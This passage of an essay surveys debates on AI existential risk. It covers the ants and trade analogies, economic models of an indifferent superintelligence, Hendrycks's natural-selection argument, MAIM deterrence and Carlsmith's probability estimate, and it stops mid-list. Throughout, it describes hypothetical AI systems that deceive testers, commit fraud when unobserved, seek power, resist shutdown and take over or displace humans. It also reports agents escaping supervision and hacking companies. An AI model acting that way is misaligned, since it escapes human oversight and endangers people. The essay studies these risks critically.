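He wasn't the first to use the example. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, answering questions from Reddit users, imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. That person needn't be an ant-hater for the ants to drown. Elon Musk told a version with a road in a 2018 documentary. Yudkowsky and Soares used a skyscraper when they spoke to Harris, and MIRI has used crabgrass on a building site, which leaves sympathy for animals out of it. The details vary, but the reasoning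 is always roughly this:

1. An AI system is far more capable than people, as people are far more capable than ants.
2. It has no wish to harm them.
3. It wants to use a place, or some material, that people need in order to live.
4. It goes ahead, and people die as a side effect.

The last line doesn't follow from the others. A builder who finds a rare orchid on the site may move the fence. The ants die only if the builder cares very little about them and has no easier option, such as moving them or building somewhere else. The comparison shows that great power and indifference can be deadly without malice, so an AI system wouldn't have to hate people to be dangerous. It doesn't show that an AI system would be indifferent. That requires an argument about training, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

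### Where people differ from ants

Building sites destroy ant colonies, but ants survive, mostly because people have no use for much of the ground they live in and would find it very hard to kill them all. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also appears in *The Last Invention*, says our survival might come to depend on the goodwill of AI systems as the survival of ants depends on ours, but ants don't owe much to our goodwill. People have driven other species extinct, including the passenger pigeon, so the stronger side does sometimes wipe out the weaker one. For AI to cause human extinction, though, its projects would have to spread over nearly everything people need, or it would need a separate reason to get rid of us.

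A superintelligence might have a reason to act against people because those who had built it could build a rival, which ants can't do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would give it a reason to act early. In this respect the comparison with ants is too comforting, since a superintelligence couldn't safely ignore us as we ignore ants. Before any AI is strong enough to overpower people, however, the same ability helps them, because they can use other AI systems to watch it.

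The analogy also fails in that ants didn't make humans, whereas humans make AI. Conitzer grants this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, then considers what ants should have asked for if they had somehow been able to make humans serve them.

In one of his stories, the humans loyally build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Nobody studies disease, because ants have no concept of it, and the colonies die of an infection that the humans might have learned to stop. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the ants and spear them. If the ants allow only actions they can recognize, they rule out antifungal drugs, and a fungus destroys the colonies.

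Conitzer assumes that the ants' control works perfectly, and he still finds no completely satisfactory version of it. So although people, unlike ants, can shape the system they are building, they may not know what to ask of it. But most of the humans in his stories only fail to help the ants and don't harm them. Apart from the anteater farms, the outcomes he describes are much milder than what happens at the building site.

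As Harris himself says, some people protect animals. Some people admire ants, and builders sometimes work around a nest. Pessimists reply that people evolved to care about others and that this concern extends to animals, whereas nothing guarantees that training will produce any such concern in a machine. That is true, but training still might, and even a slight concern might be enough if sparing people used few of the machine's resources.

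The most important difference between people and ants may be that people can talk. If someone could warn the ants that a bulldozer was coming, and the ants could offer the builders something in return for being left alone, the builders might spare them.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who hope that advanced AI will trade with us rather than kill us often hear the reply "We don't trade with ants", meaning that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we could just take it. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, disagrees with both claims. Ants could clean crevices, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. They could chase other insects off crops, carry glue into small cracks, look for smoke inside walls or spy on people. They could also agree to leave our kitchens. We can't take these services by force, because attacking the ants would get us only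 some dirt and the tiny mouthfuls of food they were eating.

Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would have to get more from the work than from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip an animal carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, they move about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams, so a colony could keep it clean for about $5 a day.

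Hiring a person for light cleaning costs around $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of it. The ants would be only a little cheaper, if at all, for a cafeteria floor. But Grace chose that example because cleaning a floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. A skyscraper or the inside of a pipe is much harder for a person to clean, but probably not much harder for an ant.

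Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or offer them something in return. They may also lack the concepts for a deal, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. A very simple message would be enough to start. For example, both sides would gain if we could tell the ants in a house that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once. An AI system, by contrast, will be able to talk to us. Grace argues that a deal wouldn't require the AI's full range of concepts, even if it has thoughts we can't follow, as we have thoughts that ants can't. She thinks even a message like "Go over there and we won't kill you" would help a lot.

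She doesn't conclude that people will be safe. Ants can do many things that we can't, but at some point AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can. People might then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she points out that AI may become very powerful before then, so people might keep various small jobs for a while after losing power.

Grace has shown that the usual reply is wrong about why we don't trade with ants, but it is less clear that talking would save the weaker side. A promise to get out of the way only saves the stronger side the effort of removing the weaker one, which for a superintelligence might be very little. The weaker side also needs somewhere to go. Ants in the kitchen can move to the garden, but if the owner is paving the garden too, they have nothing left to offer. The owner also has to keep the bargain, which the ants can't enforce.

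### Comparative advantage and horses

There is a well-known argument that trade pays even when one side is better at everything. Economists say that a producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other things to make that good than its trading partner would. Suppose an AI system and a group of people can each spend an hour making either computer chips or zinc:

| | Chips per hour | Tons of zinc per hour |
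|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 |
| People | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is 1,000 times better than the people at making chips and 100 times better at mining zinc. But for each ton of zinc it mines, it gives up 10 chips that it could have made instead, while the people give up only one. Say the people mine for ten hours and sell their 10 tons to the AI system for 5 chips a ton. They end up with 50 chips, when they could have made only 10 themselves in that time. The AI system gives 50 chips for zinc that it would have had to give up 100 chips to mine. Both sides are better off, even though the AI system is better at both tasks.

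Now suppose the people need farms, houses and electricity to stay alive, and that the AI system could use the same land and power to make another 500 chips a day. Their 10 tons of zinc save it at most 100 chips. Even if they gave it the zinc for free, it would be 400 chips a day worse off than if it took the land and power. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading when each side keeps what it owns, but not that trading is better than taking what the other side owns.

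Working horses are the usual cautionary example. After cars, trucks and tractors arrived, a horse could still pull a cart, and there was always some price at which one was worth hiring. But once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, pasture and stable, owners stopped breeding replacements and sent many of their animals to slaughter. Similarly, people might always be able to find some work in a world of superintelligent machines, but at a wage too low to buy food.

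The horse example supports a steep decline rather than extinction, because people kept some horses to ride and race. People also own property, which horses never did. Someone who loses a job can live on rental income or shares, and the owners of the world's land and chip factories would do very well if AI made both more valuable. But ownership protects people only as long as something makes the AI systems respect property.

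### When a stronger party spares a weaker one

Economists have studied this problem in the case of bandits and kings, who could also take what they liked. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies their work to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc for making paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. If governments can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc because that is cheaper than stealing it, even if the AI doesn't care about the law.

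Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If there are several such AIs, each controlling its own territory, people can move their mines to whichever one takes the least. An AI that thinks ahead will then take only part of what people produce, to avoid driving them away. If there is only one AI and people cannot escape it, he expects it to behave like a sensible tyrant, who taxes his subjects but leaves them enough to keep working.

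Whether it taxes or steals depends on how much it cares about the future. Let S be what it gets in the year it takes everything, s what it can take each year after that from people who have little reason to work, and T what it gets every year from taxing them. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). So the AI taxes if

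δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose stealing gives the AI S = 100 immediately and s = 5 in each later period, while taxing gives it T = 30 in every period. Then the AI does better by taxing if its discount factor, δ, is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed designing AI systems to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but he warns that this could make them more likely to steal.

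The model also covers harm caused as a side effect, as in the anthill comparison. If the AI's factories poison the people who mine its zinc, the AI gets less zinc, so a patient AI would keep pollution to a level the miners could tolerate.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and refuse to do more unless the AI pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that it cares little about the future. He leaves open that life could be unpleasant even without all three, for instance if the AI enslaved people but still found it worthwhile to keep them productive.

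This is a good answer to the claim that power and indifference lead straight to extinction. But in the model people are the AI's source of zinc, and robbing them only makes them produce less. Suppose instead that the AI could remove them and run the mines with its own machines, for a yearly income of 40. With δ at 0.9, replacing people is worth 100 + 360 = 460, against 300 for taxing them. Patience no longer protects people, because whenever the machines would bring in more than the tax, replacing people is worth more to the AI however much it cares about the future, and the more it cares, the more it gains. If the AI wants the land, it also can't leave people alone to live off their own small harvest, and this is what happens to the ants.

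Thompson appeals to comparative advantage in reply. A superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining, such as interstellar engineering, so it would do better to leave the zinc to people. This argument holds while computing power is scarce and keeping people alive takes few resources, but it fails once the AI can build simple mining machines that need less land and energy than a town of miners. An AI that seized power before then would have good reason to keep people alive to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, but also good reason to start building machines to replace them.

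## Dan Hendrycks: competition that favours AI systems over people

Yudkowsky, Soares and Harris mostly worry about a single machine that becomes far more capable than people and pursues the wrong goal. Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the 2023 statement on extinction, worries more about competition. He thinks people could lose control even if some developers learned to build safe systems, because others would build systems that had fewer moral constraints and made more money or won more battles. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that these systems would spread for the same reason that selfish animals do.

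### The three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection doesn't need genes, or even living things. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks says it happens wherever three conditions hold:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Early browsers differed, developers built each version on the last, and users dropped the ones that worked badly. Internet Explorer lost users to Google Chrome this way, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same underlying code as Chrome.

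Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the conditions too. Armies and companies will want different systems, and a varied group of systems tends to make better decisions than a single system. Developers often adapt an old model, and even when they train a new one, they reuse data and designs. Customers adopt some systems widely and abandon others. "Fitness" here means only how widely a system spreads, so a popular system is fit whether or not it benefits anyone.

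Hendrycks is right that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, but so do musical genres and car designs, which he also lists as things that evolve. He replies that car designs can't act and political parties can't exist without people, whereas advanced AI systems could act and could exist without people. So meeting the three conditions doesn't make something dangerous by itself, and the argument depends on which traits spread.

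### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI system that takes over a clerk's work counts as selfish even if it doesn't understand that it is replacing anyone. Because the definition is so broad, it is easy to show that some AI systems will be selfish, but much harder to show that they will lie to people or resist shutdown.

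His case for the more worrying traits starts with animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon become rare. Suppose two companies each put an AI agent in charge of sales. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable fraud when nobody is looking. If it earns more, other companies will copy it.

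Selection could also make AI systems harder to remove. If people switch off the systems they can easily do without, the ones left will run something essential, such as a power grid. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives an example of selection that has already happened. Social media platforms kept the recommendation algorithms that held people's attention longest, and platforms that refused to use addictive methods lost out to those that used them.

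Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for this and argues that they would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other rather than with us. Animals return favors, for example, but people will have few favors to offer once AI systems do everything better. Animals also help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. An animal that dies saving three siblings, each sharing half its genes, spreads more of those genes than if it had saved itself, since 3 × ½ is more than 1. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

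The comparison with cows is weakened by Hendrycks's own measure of kinship, which is shared information. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so in some ways they may have more in common with us than cows do. But an AI system could preserve what it had learned from people without keeping any people alive.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that wiser machines would be kinder. This would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the machines act on them. A machine that decided only total happiness mattered might conclude that people took up too much space and energy, and replace them with happy AI systems.

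### How people would give up control

In his article on the Darwinian argument, Hendrycks describes a chief executive who has an AI assistant draft emails. It does this better than the staff, so the executive gives it full control of the inbox. At first it only suggests purchases, but later it gets access to the bank accounts and makes them itself. After it has gone months without a mistake, nobody checks its work closely. The executive then gives it broader jobs, such as designing the next product, and notices that companies with tighter restrictions on AI are falling behind. By the end, the executive still has the title but makes no important decisions.

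Each step is reasonable, and no machine has to seize anything. The executive could take back the bank accounts, but the company would lose business to rivals that hadn't done the same. Once AI systems also design their successors, people have less and less influence over what those successors are like.

Armies face the same pressure with higher stakes. In one of Hendrycks's examples, leaders in a major war think that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat because the enemy is doing it. If autonomy would otherwise guarantee victory, it is the better choice unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Human extinction would surely be that bad, but people who believe they are fighting for survival may not think so. If both sides take the same risk independently, there is a 19% chance (1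 − 0.9²) that at least one loses control.

Hendrycks expects many people to hand over power bit by bit to many AI systems, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to outwit everybody. He thinks a system whose main goal was making paperclips would compete badly against systems without that goal, because it would waste effort on paperclips. He also thinks some misalignment is inevitable but not necessarily fatal, and he wants many imperfect safeguards rather than one perfect solution. For example, AI systems with different goals could band together against any one that tried to seize power, though he warns that they might also band together against people. In lecture slides for *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he describes the danger as a matter of degree that depends on how much competition and variety there is.

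Hendrycks's argument explains how people might lose control better than how they might die. He compares us to gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with ours. But as with Harris's ants, the comparison supports a prediction of extinction only if AI systems take nearly everything people need.

### A toy example of selection

A made-up example shows how a small advantage can add up. Suppose 1% of deployed AI systems are a variant that cuts corners, and that this variant spreads 10% faster than the rest in each generation. A generation might be one round in which companies copy the systems that did best. At the start there is one corner-cutting system for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. The variant draws level after n generations, where

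1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The variant would be easy to overlook for a long time. After 24 generations it still makes up only 9% of systems, but after 72 it makes up 91%. It would overtake the rest after 48 generations, which would take 48 years at one generation a year but less than a year at one a week. Hendrycks thinks several generations could eventually fit into a few minutes.

The example assumes that cutting corners makes a system spread faster, which is the main point in dispute. It also keeps the advantage fixed, though customers might leave after a scandal or governments might impose fines. Developers also retrain the systems they copy, and could try to remove the trait each time. When Hendrycks states the conditions for selection more precisely, he requires that traits pass to the next generation without bias, but safety training is meant to introduce a bias. Finally,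 corner-cutting systems could make up 91% of all systems without taking over the world, for example if they were all bookkeeping programs that pad invoices.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Competition is not the only danger that concerns Hendrycks. Three months after the paper on natural selection, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers by their causes:

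- **Malicious use.** Somebody could use AI to do harm on purpose. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, and AI could help a similar group start a pandemic. The suggested remedies include restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for damage.
- **An AI race.** Companies and countries could rush out unsafe systems or hand decisions to them, as in the story of the chief executive. Safety rules and international coordination would reduce the pressure.
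- **Organizational failures.** A company could have an accident, as the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant did, or let somebody steal a dangerous model. Outside audits and several layers of defense would help.
- **Rogue AI.** A system could pursue a flawed goal, seek power, or pretend to be under control when it wasn't. This calls for technical research on how to control such systems.

Solving alignment would address only some of the causes on this list. An AI system that did exactly what its user intended would be very dangerous if the user belonged to Aum Shinrikyo. The causes can also make each other worse. For example, a company racing its rivals might skip an audit that would have prevented an accident.

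Most of these disasters would stop well short of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues include permanent dictatorship among the outcomes humanity could not recover from, and they describe the risks as "serious but not insurmountable". A reader can worry about all four causes without expecting everyone to die, which makes their overview easier to accept than MIRI's argument.

### Are AI systems more like wolves or dogs?

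In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich say that animals are domesticated when people control their reproduction, and go feral when they escape that control. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) adds that when a chatbot does something dangerous, such as encouraging suicide, its maker hurries to eliminate the behavior.

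Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning that covers dog breeding to argue that selection will happen, but relies on selection in the wild, where nobody is choosing, to argue that it will produce selfish machines. They accept that AI systems bred by people could also be dangerous, since an army could breed AI weapons to be as deadly as possible.

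Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He says that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may be very different from what they would otherwise choose. Boudry answers that even rival governments have no use for weapons that attack their makers. That is true, but a government might still choose a weapon that wins battles and has a small chance of attacking its makers, as in the war example.

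Breeders are also limited by what they can notice. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin says that people can select only "external and visible characters". A company can see how much money an AI agent makes, but it may not see that some of it comes from deceiving suppliers. If the company keeps copying its most profitable agents, it may breed deceptive ones without meaning to. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders changed animals without planning to.

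Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system would hide its selfishness from testers only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the claim that AI systems become selfish by deliberately deceiving their designers, but testers can also miss faults that no system is hiding. If they catch nine in ten agents that cheat in obvious ways but only one in ten that cheat in subtle ways, subtle cheating will become the more common kind, whatever the agents intend. Hendrycks would still have to explain why designers wouldn't notice this over many generations, and Boudry and Friederich say they know of no convincing reason to expect designers to keep missing it.

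They also deny that fierce competition has to make products dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares give examples on the other side in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page of their online supplement. Volkswagen is still a giant company after cheating on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. So is Boeing, even though its managers knew about a flaw in the 737 MAX and played it down, and the crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

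The Volkswagen case is probably the closest to what Hendrycks fears. The extra fumes mostly harmed people who hadn't bought the cars, and the cheating went on for years, whereas a plane crash kills the airline's own customers and everybody hears about it. Like Volkswagen, a company that gives its AI agents too much power keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk of losing control. Consumer choice won't do much to reduce that risk, so the comparison with aviation is reassuring only if governments regulate AI well.

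Boudry and Friederich admit that this could be harder than regulating nuclear reactors, which can fail in a limited number of ways. AI systems have far more uses, and their makers don't fully understand how they work. Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers bred crops long before anyone understood genetics, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce machines that sought dominance and resisted shutdown, but only if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 had escaped supervision, but they would also have had to copy themselves to meet this condition. Boudry and Friederich suspect that superintelligent machines would plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. That would make Hendrycks's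 theory less relevant, but people still wouldn't be in control.

### Tyler Cowen asks for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen reported on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. In the post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen says he can't understand why Hendrycks finds his own paper so convincing. Biologists and economists have many formal models of selection, and Cowen asks why Hendrycks didn't build one when the future of the world was at stake.

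Cowen thinks people will choose the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and he doubts that many of us want ruthless assistants. He wants such a model to include this. He also wants it to include the contracts people can offer AI systems, much as an employer who can't watch a salesperson all day pays a commission.

To add people's choices to the toy example, suppose owners catch and scrap a fraction d of the corner-cutting systems in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutting systems to the rest then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − d), which is less than 1 if d is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If owners catch one in ten, the corner-cutting systems slowly die out. If they catch one in twenty, these systems still overtake the rest, but after 104 generations instead of 48. If cutting corners made a system spread twice as fast as the others, owners would have to catch more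 than half for the corner-cutting systems to die out.

The outcome depends on how much a system gains by cutting corners and how often people notice and object. Hendrycks estimates neither, so his argument can show that the danger is real but can't support a probability as high as 80%.

Cowen is less fair when he says that people's choices play hardly any role in the paper. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits that would help an AI system spread. He worries that seeming useful would work just as well when users can't tell the difference. He also worries that people reward systems for telling them what they want to hear, so a system can please its users and still be bad for them.

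Contracts, like trade, protect people only while the AI system can't take what it wants. Cowen suggests contracts only for "some while into the evolutionary process", and Hendrycks is mostly worried about what happens after that.

### Deterrence instead of a halt

Hendrycks took a position at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. His center had warned in its newsletter that a new Musk company would probably increase competition, and he told TIME that the warning still applied: "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor."

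Two years later, Hendrycks proposed a way to restrain competition between countries with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that voluntary pauses by companies can't end the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. But governments also have a reason to sabotage each other's projects, because a country that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate the rest. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

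They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival could secretly spoil a training run, launch a cyberattack, or bomb a data center. To keep these attacks from starting a wider war, governments would make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what was happening inside them.

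Deterrence wouldn't stop terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track advanced chips and protect the weights of the most powerful models from theft. The last part of their strategy is competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces.

MIRI's treaty requires the United States and China to agree to stop, whereas MAIM relies on each country's fear of what the other would do. MAIM may be easier to bring about, but it achieves less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but finds it implausible that it would halt progress permanently rather than slow it. The paper also warns of military escalation. If companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

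MAIM is also poorly suited to the danger that Hendrycks described in 2023. A government might bomb a data center to stop a rival from building a superintelligence next month, but it would be unlikely to do so because the rival's companies had let AI agents run their purchasing departments. The competitiveness part of the strategy could speed up the gradual handover of decisions, since Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI in military command as increasingly essential. They do say that armies should introduce it carefully and keep meaningful human control, but in the war example the pressure to win makes both difficult.

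### People who might hand over control on purpose

Nobody in the story of the chief executive wants AI systems to take over, but by September 2026 Hendrycks was warning that some people might want this. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he writes that AI systems could become capable of causing human extinction in the near future, and that some people in the industry might accept that risk.

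Hendrycks has two groups in mind. *Accelerationists* think that more intelligent beings should replace less intelligent ones, and many of them defend this by appealing to natural selection. He had already rejected that view in 2023, when he argued that evolution favours whatever spreads, good or bad. *Utilitarians* want the greatest possible total of happiness, regardless of who has it. If AI systems could get far more happiness than people out of the same electricity, a strict utilitarian would have a reason to give them all the electricity.

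Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because they have more influence at AI companies and sound kinder. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimates are that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians he discusses would endorse extinction, but he worries about less extreme choices. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, AI company employees who thought AI systems would govern better might release systems that could take control, even though they couldn't be sure that people would survive.

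To prevent this, he wants AI systems to follow something closer to commonsense morality, which allows people to care more about those close to them. He also suggests that the government could block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies once AI systems do most of the research and the companies depend less on their staff. But replacing staff with AI systems would also remove people who might notice that something was wrong, and it is the kind of handover he warned about in 2023. The essay gives no probability of extinction to compare with the figure above 80% that Cowen reported.

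## The view that the danger is serious but far from certain

Some people accept much of the argument but think extinction is far from certain. In a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill wrote that the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, around 1–40%. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90%, think little short of a worldwide halt would help. MacAskill would rather pursue many partial remedies at once, such as safety research and ways to slow an intelligence explosion, because he thinks each would lower the risk a little.

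### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to calculate a figure for the risk. He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make plans and carry them out, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

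He worries that such a system, if it had the wrong goals, would work against anyone who tried to fix the problem, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Carlsmith gives six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
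| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
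| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it would be very difficult to build a system that never sought power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and they can monitor it and limit its abilities. He thinks training hard against power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless a system was hiding them. However, a developer might use a risky system because it was very profitable, or because a rival was about to use one.

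Premise 5 involves a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing all its power. Carlsmith thinks the world might respond effectively after a disaster on that scale, though he isn't confident that it would.

His 5% is an estimate of existential catastrophe, by which he means a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be. People could survive such a catastrophe, so the chance of extinction in his scenarios must be lower than 5%, unless everyone dies whenever AI takes over.

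Carlsmith doesn't treat the figure as precise. When he used low and high guesses for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Events since then have made the first two premises much more likely. AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, companies compete to sell them, and models find security flaws that experts had missed for decades. If both premises are now certain and the other four figures stay the same, the product is 9.9%. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control what AI systems aim at, but if APS systems are already here or nearly here, developers had only a few of those years.

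The table also helps show where he disagrees with MIRI. If a reader treats the first two premises as certain, raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 95% increases the result from 9.9% to 56%, even with premise 4 still at 65%. So most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether people could contain a failure.

### Does counting steps make the danger look too small?

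Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% is "much too low". One reason to distrust the figure is an objection to this way of estimating that Yudkowsky had made years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, so he put Trump's overall chances at about 2%.

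Trump got through the first four stages. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky says that estimates like this go wrong in three ways:

- People forget to update. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than Silver had believed, so the remaining stages should look easier. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little when they only imagine the early successes.
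- People overlook other routes. An outcome may be possible even if one of the listed stages never happens.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody is willing to go above 80% for any one step, then ten steps will bring the total down to 11%, however likely the outcome really is.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of many steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of only one realistic route to revival. He said he hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, since he would have signed up if the estimate had been higher. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust the probabilities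 fully.

Kaufman defends the method by pointing to businesses, which estimate how many people will buy a product by multiplying the shares who get through each stage of the sale. He says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many earlier customers dropped out at each stage, and nobody can do that for AI takeovers. The example shows that multiplication works with good inputs, which are missing here. Silver's mistake doesn't settle much either, because it is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after the forecast had started to look bad.

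Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried to guard against it. His probabilities are conditional, and he repeats the calculation with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he chose the numbers to make the versions agree, and he says himself that the exercise does little to remove bias. He accepts the point about other routes and calls his total a lower bound, since somebody might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things would have to go wrong.

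The choice of question can also lower an estimate. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complains that Carlsmith asks how likely the world is to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how likely it is to reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith's question leads to a lower estimate of the risk because getting through the next few decades is easier than becoming permanently safe.

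*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a writer can make an event look more likely than it is by listing many ways for it to happen. If ten independent routes to disaster each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 65%. If closer study lowered the chance for each route to 2%, the total would be only 18%.

Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to check whether Carlsmith's two 40% figures allow for everything that the earlier premises imply. If people have strong incentives to build these systems, for example, they may also be tempted to skip tests. But the objection can't show what the figures should be, because that takes evidence about AI.

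### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive, partly to make optimists say which outcome they are counting on. They describe four:

1. **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody can build an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. **Cultural plateau.** People could build such systems, but humanity bans the research.
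3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
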